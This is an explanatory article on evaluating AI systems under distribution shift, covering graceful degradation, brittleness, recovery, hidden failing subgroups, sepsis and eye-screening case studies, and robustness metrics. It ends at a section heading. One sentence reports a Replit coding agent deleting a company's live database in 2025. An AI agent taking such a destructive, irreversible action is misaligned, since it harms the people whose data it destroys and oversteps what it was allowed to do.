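# Evaluating AI systems when conditions change: graceful degradation, confident errors and recovery from failure

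## What do distribution shift, graceful degradation and recovery mean?

An evaluation of an AI system usually runs it on a fixed set of test cases and counts the correct answers. That count describes performance under the test's conditions, but conditions change when the system is in use. Customers write differently, a tool goes offline, or the company changes its rules. Evaluating a system under changed conditions means finding out how much of the tested performance remains, whether anyone can tell when it has dropped, and what it takes to repair the damage. The vocabulary for this comes from several fields that developed their terms separately. Statisticians named the kinds of change, builders of fault-tolerant computers contributed "graceful degradation", and safety researchers who study places like emergency rooms contributed much of the language of brittleness and resilience. Some of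 the terms overlap, and a few have competing definitions.

A hypothetical broadband company has a system that reads each customer message and sends it to one of two queues, billing or technical faults. The system uses a model, a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Here the examples are old messages, each with the queue that staff chose for it. The company checks the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers and a rule for scoring them. The model gets 925 of 1,000 test messages right, so its accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, is 92.5%.

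A later version of the product is an agent, which is a language model (a model that produces text) that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools. The older version only labels messages, while the agent can look up the account, issue a refund and close the request. The model reads files, calls those tools and acts through software called the harness. An agent's benchmark score measures the model and the harness together, so replacing either one counts as a change of conditions.

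Then the company opens in a second country.

### Three ways for the data to change

Write x for a message and y for its correct queue. The distribution P(x, y) describes how often each combination of message and queue turns up. Most machine learning assumes that the examples in training and the examples in use come from the same distribution. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, define dataset shift, another name for distribution shift, as the breakdown of that assumption: P(x, y) in use differs from P(x, y) in training. The distribution factors in two ways,

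P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y),

where P(y|x) is the probability that y is the right queue given message x, and P(x|y) is the probability of message x among those that belong in queue y. The main kinds of shift differ in which factor moves and which stays put.

In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while P(y|x) stays the same. (A covariate is an input feature. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) credits the concept to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira.) Customers in the second country mix English with a local language, but someone who reads both would still send each message to the same place as before. Accuracy can fall anyway, because the model had few mixed messages to learn from. Suppose it sorts plain English messages with 95% accuracy and mixed ones with 70%. In the first country, one message in ten is mixed, so overall accuracy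 is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%. In the second, six in ten are mixed, so overall accuracy falls to 80%, even though the model's accuracy on each type of message is unchanged.

In **label shift**, the frequencies of the outcomes, P(y), change while P(x|y) stays the same. The network in the new country is unreliable, so technical faults rise from 20% of messages to 50%, but customers describe each kind of problem the same way as at home. Suppose the ambiguous sentence "my payment didn't go through" appears in 10% of billing messages and 20% of technical ones. Out of 1,000 messages at home, 80 billing messages and 40 technical ones contain it, so "billing" is the right answer two times in three. In the new country the counts are 50 and 100, so "billing" is right one time in three. A model that still answers "billing" is now wrong on most of these messages, and its stated confidence no longer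 matches its accuracy.

*Shift Happens* (2021) explains how to correct for this using Bayes' theorem. The correction multiplies the old probability of each queue by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to one. This gives 2/3 × 0.5/0.8 for billing and 1/3 × 0.5/0.2 for technical faults, which rescale to 1/3 and 2/3. The company can skip retraining if it knows the new frequencies.

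**Concept shift** is a change in the right answer for the same input, that is, a change in P(y|x). At home, "please replace my router" is a technical matter. In the new country, customers rent their routers and the billing team handles exchanges, so the same message is a billing matter. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives an example from lending, where a sudden turn in the economy or a new loan policy changes which applicants count as good risks. Reweighting old examples doesn't help unless someone knows how P(y|x) has changed, which is why *Shift Happens* describes concept shift as hard to adapt to in general.

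Label shift also alters P(y|x), as the payment example showed, but unlike in concept shift, the change can be calculated from the new label frequencies.

Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, data alone cannot separate label shift from covariate shift. The broadband company may see that incoming messages look different, but either kind of shift could have caused the change. To tell which it was, someone has to label a sample by hand or know something about the causes. In medical diagnosis, the disease produces the symptoms, so a change in how common the disease is will show up as label shift. Support messages are partly like this, since the customer's problem produces the message. But the company decides which team handles which problem, and it can change those assignments.

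Covariate shift and label shift dominate the research literature partly because they are convenient to study. In both, one conditional distribution stays fixed, which makes the mathematics manageable, and *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) gives this as the reason for the attention they have had. Real deployments may not change so neatly, and moving a system to a new country could easily bring all three shifts at once. González and colleagues generated different kinds of shift deliberately and tested methods for estimating how common each class is in new data. Many methods known to withstand label shift did not necessarily withstand the other kinds, and none was robust to every kind in the study. A claim that a system is "robust to distribution shift" should therefore specify which kind of shift and how much.

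The terminology is also inconsistent. González and colleagues list "prior probability shift", "target shift", "class-prior change" and "global drift" as other names for label shift, and some writers have used "concept shift" for dataset shift in general.

### Degrading by design

The phrase "graceful degradation" comes from engineers who wanted computers to keep working while parts of them broke. A fault-tolerant system relies on a failure model, which typically limits how many parts may fail at once. Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007), in *Graceful Degradation Via Versions*, point out that failures sometimes exceed this limit, and the system then departs from its specification or becomes unavailable. They propose graceful degradation to complement fault tolerance by handling the cases the failure model leaves out.

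Herlihy and Wing (1991), in *Specifying graceful degradation*, formalised the idea as a relaxation lattice. The designer writes a set of constraints on the program's behaviour. The program meets its preferred specification while it can satisfy all of them. When the environment makes that impossible, the program falls back to a weaker set, which permits extra behaviour that is "undesired but tolerated".

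Suppose one constraint on the support system is that each message reaches the right specialist queue, and another is that staff receive the oldest message first. If the translation tool fails, the designer may drop the first constraint and send everything to a general queue in order of arrival. If the timestamps fail, messages reach the right queue in any order. If both fail, staff get a general queue in no order. That makes four specifications, from strict to loose. Even the loosest rules out losing a message, though it allows a slow answer from a generalist. Shelton and Koopman (2002), in *Using Architectural Properties to Model System-Wide Graceful Degradation*, described the lattice as current practice and said the aim was to shed non-critical features and keep critical ones.

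*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) set out terms that much of computing still uses. A fault is the cause of an error. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure occurs when the service that users receive departs from correct service. In a system that routes customer messages, an outdated routing table is a fault, the wrong queue in a message's record is an error, and a customer's two-day wait for the wrong team is a failure. Many errors never cause a failure, because something overwrites them or nobody needs the incorrect record.

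A system that loses some functions but still offers a useful subset has suffered a partial failure and runs in a degraded mode. The taxonomy also separates signalled failures, which come with a warning, from unsignalled ones. It includes failures of the warning mechanism itself, which can raise false alarms or give no warning when a failure occurs. Failure is defined by what the system is for, so a service can comply with its written specification and still fail because its users find it unacceptable. In that case, the specification was at fault.

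Dymond (2021), in *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields*, applies the idea to machine learning, where it means making the best of the drop in performance as a model processes data further and further from its training distribution. Dymond sees less danger in the errors themselves than in the high confidence with which models often make them on unfamiliar data. The survey is about vision systems, but its options are easy to apply elsewhere. A model can flag its uncertainty and leave the case to an operator. It can give a coarser answer; for example, a disaster-response drone might report that an area is flooded without identifying the kind of land under the water. It can also try to identify categories for which it had no examples. Dymond calls these approaches passive, because the model needs no further input, and contrasts them with active ones, in which developers update or retrain the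 model.

Something gets lost on the way from one field to the other. In Herlihy and Wing's setting a site crashes or a network splits, and the designer has decided beforehand which behaviour is acceptable when that happens. When a message in an unfamiliar mixture of languages reaches the support model, nothing crashes. The program runs normally and returns a queue, as it always does. There is no event to trigger a fallback, and often no specification of what the fallback should be. That is why visibility has to be part of the definition for AI systems. Graceful degradation here means that performance falls gradually and visibly as conditions worsen, and that the harm stays within bounds. These properties can come apart. Accuracy may slide for months without anyone hearing of it, which is gradual and not graceful. A system that abruptly stops and announces that it has stopped is at least visible.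 (Putting a number on "gradually" takes some care, and there is more than one formula for it.)

### Brittleness, and stretching past the limit

Brittleness is the opposite of graceful degradation. A brittle system performs well up to a limit, then its performance falls suddenly and steeply. The safety researcher David Woods describes every system as having an envelope, a range of conditions it can handle with finite resources. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016), he defines brittleness as the rapid fall-off or collapse that occurs when events push a system past the edge of its envelope. The edge may be sharp or blurred, and it moves. Woods says the people responsible are usually too confident about where it lies.

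Woods contrasts brittleness with graceful extensibility, which differs from graceful degradation. It is a system's ability to stretch beyond its limits when something surprising happens, by bringing in new resources, responses and priorities. His example is an emergency room that reorganises itself after a mass-casualty event. *Resilience* (2025), on the blog Surfing Complexity, explains the term as a combination of graceful degradation and software extensibility, which makes it easy to add unforeseen features to a program later. At the broadband company, sending hard messages to a general queue is graceful degradation, while graceful extensibility would be a supervisor borrowing two bilingual colleagues from the sales department and having a new routing rule running by the afternoon.

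Woods wants to measure saturation, meaning how much of the capacity to respond is already in use and how much remains for the next event. The supervisor, for example, can borrow two colleagues only once. His evidence comes from case studies, including some of hospitals and military surprise, and does not yield a benchmark score. It still matters to anyone evaluating a deployed system because, according to Woods, people in various roles anticipate trouble and fill the gaps, which makes it easy for others to miss how brittle the system is. If support staff quietly re-sort the misdirected messages, the company's figures may look fine until those staff are away.

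"Resilience" covers all of this and more. The *System Resilience* entry in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, divides it into avoiding adversity, withstanding it and recovering from it. Woods notes that some writers use the word to mean rebound after a shock, while others mean robustness, the ability to absorb a wider range of disturbances. A system may be good at one and poor at the other, so the narrower terms are less ambiguous.

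### What counts as recovery

Avižienis and colleagues call the period of incorrect service an outage and the return to correct service a restoration. They use "fault tolerance" for what a system does by itself and "maintenance" when an outside agent, such as a repairman, takes part. But they note that repair by people also counts as fault tolerance if the system's boundary includes those people. Whether "the system recovered" therefore depends on where the evaluator drew that boundary.

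Suppose the agent mistakes forty open requests in the new country for duplicates and closes them. "Recovery" could mean any of the following.

- **The system repairs its own error.** The agent rereads the records, detects the mismatch and reopens the requests.
- **A person repairs it.** A supervisor spots the closures in a log and reverses them.
- **The task gets done some other way.** The customers telephone, and staff solve their problems by hand. The forty records stay wrong.

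An evaluator who checks only whether customers got help would count the telephone calls as a success, while one who checks only the database would count them as a failure. Recoverability has to cover how fully, how quickly and with what resources the system or a person can both restore the earlier state and finish the task. The 2004 taxonomy's criteria for severity similarly include the length of an outage and the extent of data corruption, along with the ability to recover from that corruption.

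Sometimes a system cannot return to its full original state. Lin, Kulkarni and Jhumka (2017), in *Automation of fault-tolerant graceful degradation*, consider degraded behaviour instead of complete recovery because they start from programs that cannot fully recover. An agent's actions often cannot be fully undone either. If an agent closes a request and e-mails the customer to say so, a supervisor can reopen the request but cannot unsend the e-mail.

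### The course of a failure

In a failure of this kind, conditions change and performance then falls. Someone may notice the drop, and the damage may be repaired.

When the company switches the agent on in the second country, the messages might contain a language mixture that was rare in the benchmark, and accuracy might drop from 92.5% to 80%. If the agent passes doubtful cases to staff, or if staff compare a sample of its decisions with their own, they learn of the drop in the first week. Otherwise, the agent goes on issuing refunds and closing requests at its usual speed, and its wrong decisions look the same in the log as its right ones. Once someone notices, recovery depends on whether the log holds enough detail to reverse the actions, whether anyone has the authority and time to do it, and how many of the actions were reversible.

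A system can do well at one step and still fail at the next. A small drop in accuracy that nobody detects can do more harm than a large one that triggers an alarm within an hour, and even a prompt alarm is of limited use if the refunds have already been paid.

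## Why can a system with high accuracy still fail its users?

An accuracy score counts every error once, whatever its consequences. Suppose two systems each handle 1,000 cases and get 900 of them right. System A flags 80 of its 100 errors as doubtful, while system B flags only 10. A flagged error costs the user one minute, because a person looks at the case and corrects it before anything happens. An unflagged error costs 60 minutes, since someone has to discover it later, work out what it affected and put that right. For now, assume that neither system ever flags a correct answer. The time lost is

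A: 80 × 1 + 20 × 60 = 1,280 minutes,

B: 10 × 1 + 90 × 60 = 5,410 minutes.

Both systems are 90% accurate, but B costs its users more than four times as much as A. If B kept flagging one error in ten, it would have to cut its errors from 100 to 23 to cost less than A.

False alarms add to the time A's users lose, though at first not by much. If checking a correct answer also takes one minute, A could flag all 900 of its correct answers and its users would still lose only 2,180 minutes in total. But people who check hundreds of correct answers may stop checking. If A's users ignored every flag, they would lose an hour to each of the 100 errors, or 6,000 minutes, which is worse than B. Leaving aside the time spent on false alarms, A loses its advantage once users ignore seven flags in eight. The WIRED article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that hospital workers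 at Duke University, overwhelmed by pop-up warnings of sepsis, a dangerous response to infection that damages organs, learned to dismiss them.

The 60-minute figure also applies only if repair is possible. When a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a company's live database in 2025, the harm depended on whether anyone could restore the data. The example also holds only if people benefit from the correct answers, and they may not. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes an experiment in which people who consulted chatbots identified a medical problem less often than people who used a search engine, although the chatbots did well when tested alone.

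The totals also don't show which users the errors affect. A's 20 unflagged errors might affect 20 unrelated customers, or only the few who write in one language.

### A failing group inside a good average

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues studied this problem in X-ray classifiers in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). Hidden stratification means the data contain distinct groups of cases that nobody has labelled separately. A large, easy group can keep the average high while the model does badly on a small one.

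One of the classifiers detected pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in a public collection of chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.87. (AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.) A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had one. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Apparently the model had partly learned to recognise the treatment. Patients with a drain are already in a doctor's care, whereas an untreated pneumothorax can kill, so the model was weakest where a warning would have been most useful. A clinic that sees mostly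 untreated patients should expect an AUC closer to 0.77 than to 0.87.

A hip-fracture detector showed a smaller gap. It detected 98.1% of fractures overall and 90.0% of the subtle ones. Only 38 fractures were subtle, so the lower figure comes from about four misses.

A specialist can look for such groups by listing the important ones in advance and labeling the test data accordingly, but this covers only the groups the specialist thinks of. Reviewing the errors, which is how the drains were noticed, can miss a group too rare to form a pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried a simple clustering algorithm, which groups images by how similarly the network represents them. It worked fairly well on the chest X-rays, where drains appeared in 17% of the images in a cluster with many errors and 84% of those in a cluster with few, but it separated almost nothing on a set of bone X-rays.

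*Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the records available to developers still often don't match the groups that matter clinically. Some failures are linked to properties of the image that no clinical record contains, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026). Clustering may miss these failures, because training tends to make a network ignore that kind of variation.

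### Equal on the test, different in use

Two models trained with the same code and data can have the same accuracy and still behave differently under new conditions. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the seed, a number that sets the network's random starting state. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning test cases from the same distribution as the training data. Developers can't distinguish these models by their test scores, so which one they get depends on chance.

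D'Amour and colleagues exposed the differences with stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal a particular weakness in a model. They trained the image classifier ResNet-50 fifty times, changing only the seed. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, the fifty models averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The shift itself lowered the average, but the wider spread comes from underspecification. Models with nearly the same ImageNet scores now differed by several points, and those scores did not reliably predict which would do better. The size of the effect depended on the stress test, and on brightened images the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

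In a medical experiment with the same design, researchers made ten copies of a model for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The copies again differed only in the random start of the final training stage. The researchers tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. AUC varied more among the copies on the new camera than on the standard test, by more than the smaller sample of 287 images could easily explain. Two copies gave about equally trustworthy probabilities on the familiar cameras, but the trustworthiness of their probabilities differed clearly on the new one.

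Underspecification is a different problem from a misleading pattern in the data. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they suspect are cancerous, so the marks do predict cancer in training images, and any model that does as well as possible on those images will use them. With underspecification, a sound model may be among the candidates, but the developer can't identify it with the standard test. A stress test might help, if the developer runs it on the exact copy that will go into use. A result for another copy of "the same" model is weaker evidence than it looks.

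### Eye screening in Thailand

Google developed a system that screens retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy. Before the system reached Thai clinics, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared such an algorithm with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. All of the images were gradable, meaning clear enough to assess.

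Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) then observed the system at work in eleven Thai clinics and interviewed the nurses for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. According to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, confirming a diagnosis could take up to ten weeks, whereas the system could return a result in ten minutes. But it rejected images below a quality threshold that the clinics often could not meet. The WIRED article reports that the system rejected more than 20% of patients' images and mentions variable lighting as a cause. Slow internet connections also caused problems.

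A refusal is a visible failure and is usually safer than a guess, but it still leaves the patient without a result and the nurse with more work. Accuracy on accepted images doesn't count refusals. If a system rejected 20% of images and read 90% of the rest correctly, it would give a correct answer for only 72 patients in 100.

Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* reports that the team changed the procedure so that specialists reviewed ungradable images before anyone referred the patient. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a larger trial, which ran from December 2018 to March 2020 and included 7,651 patients. The system reached 94.7% accuracy for vision-threatening disease. Regional specialists also read every image as a safety measure, so the trial tested the software with human backup. A commentary on the trial, *Artificial Intelligence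 Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, praised the evidence of robustness but listed the practical advantages of AI, such as getting more patients to attend their referrals, as an open question.

### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals use, sells a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised alerts on 18% of all stays.

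Accuracy would have been a poor guide here because sepsis is rare. The counts imply that the model caught 843 cases and raised false alarms on 6,128 other stays, so it was correct for about 80% of stays. A program that never raised an alert would have been correct for 93%. A more useful measure is the number of sepsis patients the model flagged who had not received antibiotics from their doctors in time. There were 183, or 7% of sepsis cases.

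Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap between the two AUCs to different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explained that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on that test by picking up signs that doctors have already reacted. Singh thought Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients, though he did not call its analysis wrong. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions.

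In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, broadly in line with Epic's own figures. But catching 60% of cases required an alert threshold of 14 at one site and 37 at a second, so a threshold that suits one hospital may be badly wrong for another. In August 2025, Epic said that 731 hospitals were using the new version and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

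A good test result may not carry over to the ward. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from June 2026, found an AUC of 0.86 when it counted one verdict per hospital stay. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and staff have to deal with the alerts as they arrive. When the researchers counted each prediction separately, the AUC fell to 0.62, and there were roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. The preprint describes that load as probably unsustainable in routine care. This was a validation study, not an accident investigation, but both figures describe the same model in the same hospitals, and a buyer who saw only the first would have expected far more useful alerts.

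It is hard to establish how common such concealed failures are. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 36 public incidents and judged 53% of them silent, meaning they were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. Bajaj also cites a case in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the variety of the system's outputs shrank by a factor of 6.5. The 53% figure calls for caution because it comes from one independent researcher, whose leading examples include the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, and because incidents that become public are not a random sample of failures.

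### The case for accuracy

Accuracy is easy to measure because it requires only a set of cases and an answer key. Separate teams can run the same test and compare their scores, and they can repeat it on next year's model. The worked example, by contrast, required figures for the time lost to each of two kinds of error. Someone would have to time real repairs to find those figures, and another company's would be different.

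Accuracy also often predicts performance elsewhere, a relationship that researchers have measured across many models. D'Amour and colleagues' work on underspecification offers some evidence for it too. They ran their stress tests on BiT, a classifier that is larger than ResNet-50 and was pre-trained on far more images. BiT scored 86.2% on ImageNet against ResNet-50's 75.9%, and it also did better on all five of the stress tests they reported, with 55.5% against 19.7% on pixelated images. The ImageNet score alone would have been enough to choose well between those two models. It doesn't help when models score nearly the same, as the fifty copies of ResNet-50 did.

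Epic's second version also beat the first on every measure at all four health systems, so its better summary score came with a gain for staff. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the visits it flagged involved sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version.

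## How is graceful degradation measured?

To measure how gracefully a system degrades, an evaluator tests it under steadily worse conditions and records the accuracy at each step. Suppose two image classifiers, P and Q, both get 95% of clear photographs right. The evaluator adds more and more fog to the same photographs, in five levels of severity, and gets these accuracies in percent:

| Severity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
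|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95 | 92 | 88 | 83 | 77 | 70 |
| Q | 95 | 95 | 95 | 94 | 90 | 41 |

Averaged over severities 1 to 5, Q scores 83% and P scores 82%, so a ranking by the mean puts Q first. But P degrades gracefully, never losing more than 7 points from one level to the next, while Q is brittle and loses 49 points between severities 4 and 5. Many common metrics are averages of some kind and rank Q above P, which is the wrong order for anyone worried about a sudden collapse.

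### Drops, ratios and worst groups

Write A₀ for accuracy under the original conditions and Aₛ for accuracy at severity s. The absolute drop is

A₀ − Aₛ,

which at severity 5 is 25 points for P and 54 for Q. The retention ratio is

Aₛ / A₀,

which at severity 5 is 0.74 for P and 0.43 for Q. Both measures expose Q at that level. Averaged over all five levels, both favour it, with a mean drop of 12 points against 13 and a mean retention of 0.87 against 0.86.

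A ratio is also hard to interpret without the two accuracies behind it, because ratios make weak systems look better than they are. A system that falls from 40% to 36% retains 0.90 of its accuracy, while one that falls from 95% to 81% retains only 0.85. The weak system gets the better ratio although it is wrong nearly two times in three. Its absolute drop is smaller too, because it had less accuracy to lose. If the test consists of questions with four options, guessing alone gets 25%, and it makes sense to count only the accuracy above that. The weak system then keeps 11 of its 15 points (0.73) and the strong one 56 of its 70 (0.80), so the strong system does better. The weak system looks better again if we compare errors, since its errors grow from 60% to 64% while the strong system's nearly quadruple, from 5% to 19%.

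Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, scored more than 500 models with an averaged retention ratio,

(1/N) · Σᵢ pᵢ / p₀,

where pᵢ is performance on the i-th of N shifted datasets and p₀ is performance on data like the training data. They chose the mean over the worst case because they wanted the highest-scoring models to do well on every shift. A mean doesn't guarantee that: retentions of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4 average 0.8, the same as three retentions of 0.8. Their overall reliability score does count ordinary accuracy separately, which takes away some of the weak model's advantage.

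Worst-group accuracy replaces the mean with a minimum,

min over g of A(g),

where g runs over groups of cases, such as hospitals or languages. If each severity counts as a group, P scores 70 and Q scores 41. For the X-ray classifier that had partly learned to recognise chest drains, the same idea would have put the AUC of 0.77 in the headline instead of 0.87. The drawback is noise. Suppose a system is truly 90% accurate on each of 20 groups, and the test has 50 cases per group. The lowest of the 20 scores will typically be about 82%, by chance alone. The evaluator needs either larger groups or an honest margin of error.

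### Scoring against a reference model

Severity 3 of one kind of damage may be much harder than severity 3 of another. Fog often hides what an object is, for example, while a change in brightness usually doesn't. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, dealt with this by dividing each classifier's errors by those of a fixed, older one. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet photographs, including noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, at five severities each. For a classifier f and a corruption c, the corruption error is

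CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, c, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, c, s),

where E is the error rate and AlexNet is a neural network from 2012. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions, in percent. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scores 76.7, so it makes roughly a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet on damaged images.

It also makes far fewer errors on clean images, 23.9% against 43.5%. To separate the two effects, Hendrycks and Dietterich defined a relative version. As *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) also explains, it subtracts the clean error from the corruption errors:

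Relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, c, s) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, c, s) − E(AlexNet, clean)].

On relative mCE, ResNet-50 scores 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet. It is more accurate than AlexNet on damaged images because it is more accurate overall, but damage reduces its accuracy about as steeply. DenseNet-121 is slightly less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images, with a 25.6% error rate, but it does better on both mCE (73.4) and relative mCE (92.8). Someone choosing between the two for foggy roads by clean ImageNet accuracy would therefore have picked the less robust classifier.

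A system scores well on plain mCE if its error under damage is low, however it achieves this. It scores well on relative mCE if its performance declines little, so relative mCE, like a retention ratio, can make a weak system look good. Neither would reveal the problem with Q, because both first add up the errors at the five severities. P's errors sum to 90 and Q's to 85. After subtracting the clean error of 5 at each level, the sums are 65 and 60. Q therefore scores better on both versions, whatever the reference model.

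Adding up the severities treats all of them as equally important. Hendrycks and Dietterich actually define corruption robustness as an average weighted by how often each corruption occurs in the real world, but mCE gives the 15 types equal weight. A severity-weighted error makes the weights explicit,

Σₛ wₛ · Eₛ,

where wₛ can stand for the frequency of severity s, the cost of an error there, or the product of both. Suppose 2% of foggy photographs are at severity 5 and the rest are spread evenly over severities 1 to 4. P's weighted error is then 15.3% and Q's is 7.6%, so Q looks about twice as good. But errors in the thickest fog may cost more, because the human driver can't see either. Once an error at severity 5 costs more than about 14 times as much as one at the other levels, P becomes the better choice. The formula can detect the danger in Q, but only if someone has put a high enough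 price on it beforehand.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how often a classifier changes its answer between nearly identical frames. In sequences that gradually rescale a picture, ResNet-18 changed its top answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. A company could compute this flip rate on live inputs without knowing the correct answers, but a model that repeats the same wrong answer would get a perfect score.

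### Effective robustness and accuracy on the line

A model that is more accurate before a shift is usually more accurate after it too, so a new training method can look robust when it has only raised accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate after the shift, but it lost 14 points, while the first lost 5.

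They evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and plotted accuracy before each shift against accuracy after it. One of the shifts was ImageNetV2, a separately collected reproduction of the original test set. The models without special training for robustness lay almost exactly on a line there. (Taori and colleagues fitted the line after stretching the scale near 0% and 100%, where an extra point is harder to gain.) Call the line β, so that β(x) is the accuracy one would expect after the shift from a model that scored x before it. Effective robustness is the difference between the actual and the expected result:

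ρ(f) = A_after(f) − β(A_before(f)).

If the line predicted 69% for the model that started at 80%, its actual 75% would give ρ = +6 points. If it predicted 80% for the model that started at 90%, the actual 76% would give ρ = −4 points.

A network with a high ρ can still be less accurate after a shift than an ordinary one. Some networks are specially trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image computed to fool a classifier. On a test of consistency across video frames, these networks had an average ρ of 6.7 points. Taori and colleagues also calculated relative robustness, which is the accuracy after the shift with the special training minus the accuracy after the shift without it. This averaged −8.5 points for the ResNet-50 models, which means the training had lowered accuracy so much that the ordinary models still did better on the shifted frames.

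Most of the robustness methods tested made little or no difference on natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, but it helped only sometimes. One model trained with 300 million extra images cut the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5, while another trained on the same collection had a ρ of −0.23. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) describes larger, later gains from CLIP, which learned from images paired with text and lay well above the line of ImageNet-trained models. Using more or less of the same data moves a model along the line but not off it.

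Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, also found strong correlations between accuracy before and after a shift on variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (a set of small images), and on two WILDS datasets, one of satellite images and one of wildlife images. WILDS, released the same year, is a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts between sites, devices and periods. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, summarise its lesson as being that ordinary test accuracy systematically overstates performance. Miller and colleagues' result is compatible with that, since ordinary accuracy on the satellite and wildlife images overstated how well models would do after the shift but mostly ranked them correctly.

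Miller and colleagues reported weaker correlations for some synthetic corruptions and for Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset of tissue images. Corso and colleagues also found a weaker correlation on Camelyon17. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that the correlation can turn negative when training data are noisy and the inputs contain many nuisance features, which don't help determine the right answer. They also proved a lower bound on a linear classifier's error after a shift under such conditions.

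Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo objected instead that the benchmarks themselves may be at fault. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes their argument. Some training data contain spurious correlations, such as that between a collapsed lung and a chest drain, which disappear when the model is used. A benchmark meant to test whether a model ignores these correlations has to give lower scores to models that rely on them. It is "misspecified" for this purpose if models that exploit every correlation in the training data still do well after the shift. Salaudeen and Koyejo show that well-specified benchmarks don't exhibit accuracy on the line. Many of the image datasets they examined from the WILDS and DomainBed collections do, so they count as misspecified.

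This is a persuasive criticism of how researchers compare training methods, but it doesn't make the observed lines false. If a company's new sites differ from its old ones in the way the satellite images in WILDS do, ordinary accuracy will probably rank its candidate models well. The company still has to find out whether its own shift is of that kind, and it can't do that from a line fitted to someone else's data. Effective robustness has the same limitation. Where the points scatter, β predicts poorly, and ρ mainly measures the error in that prediction.

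### Do synthetic corruptions predict natural shifts?

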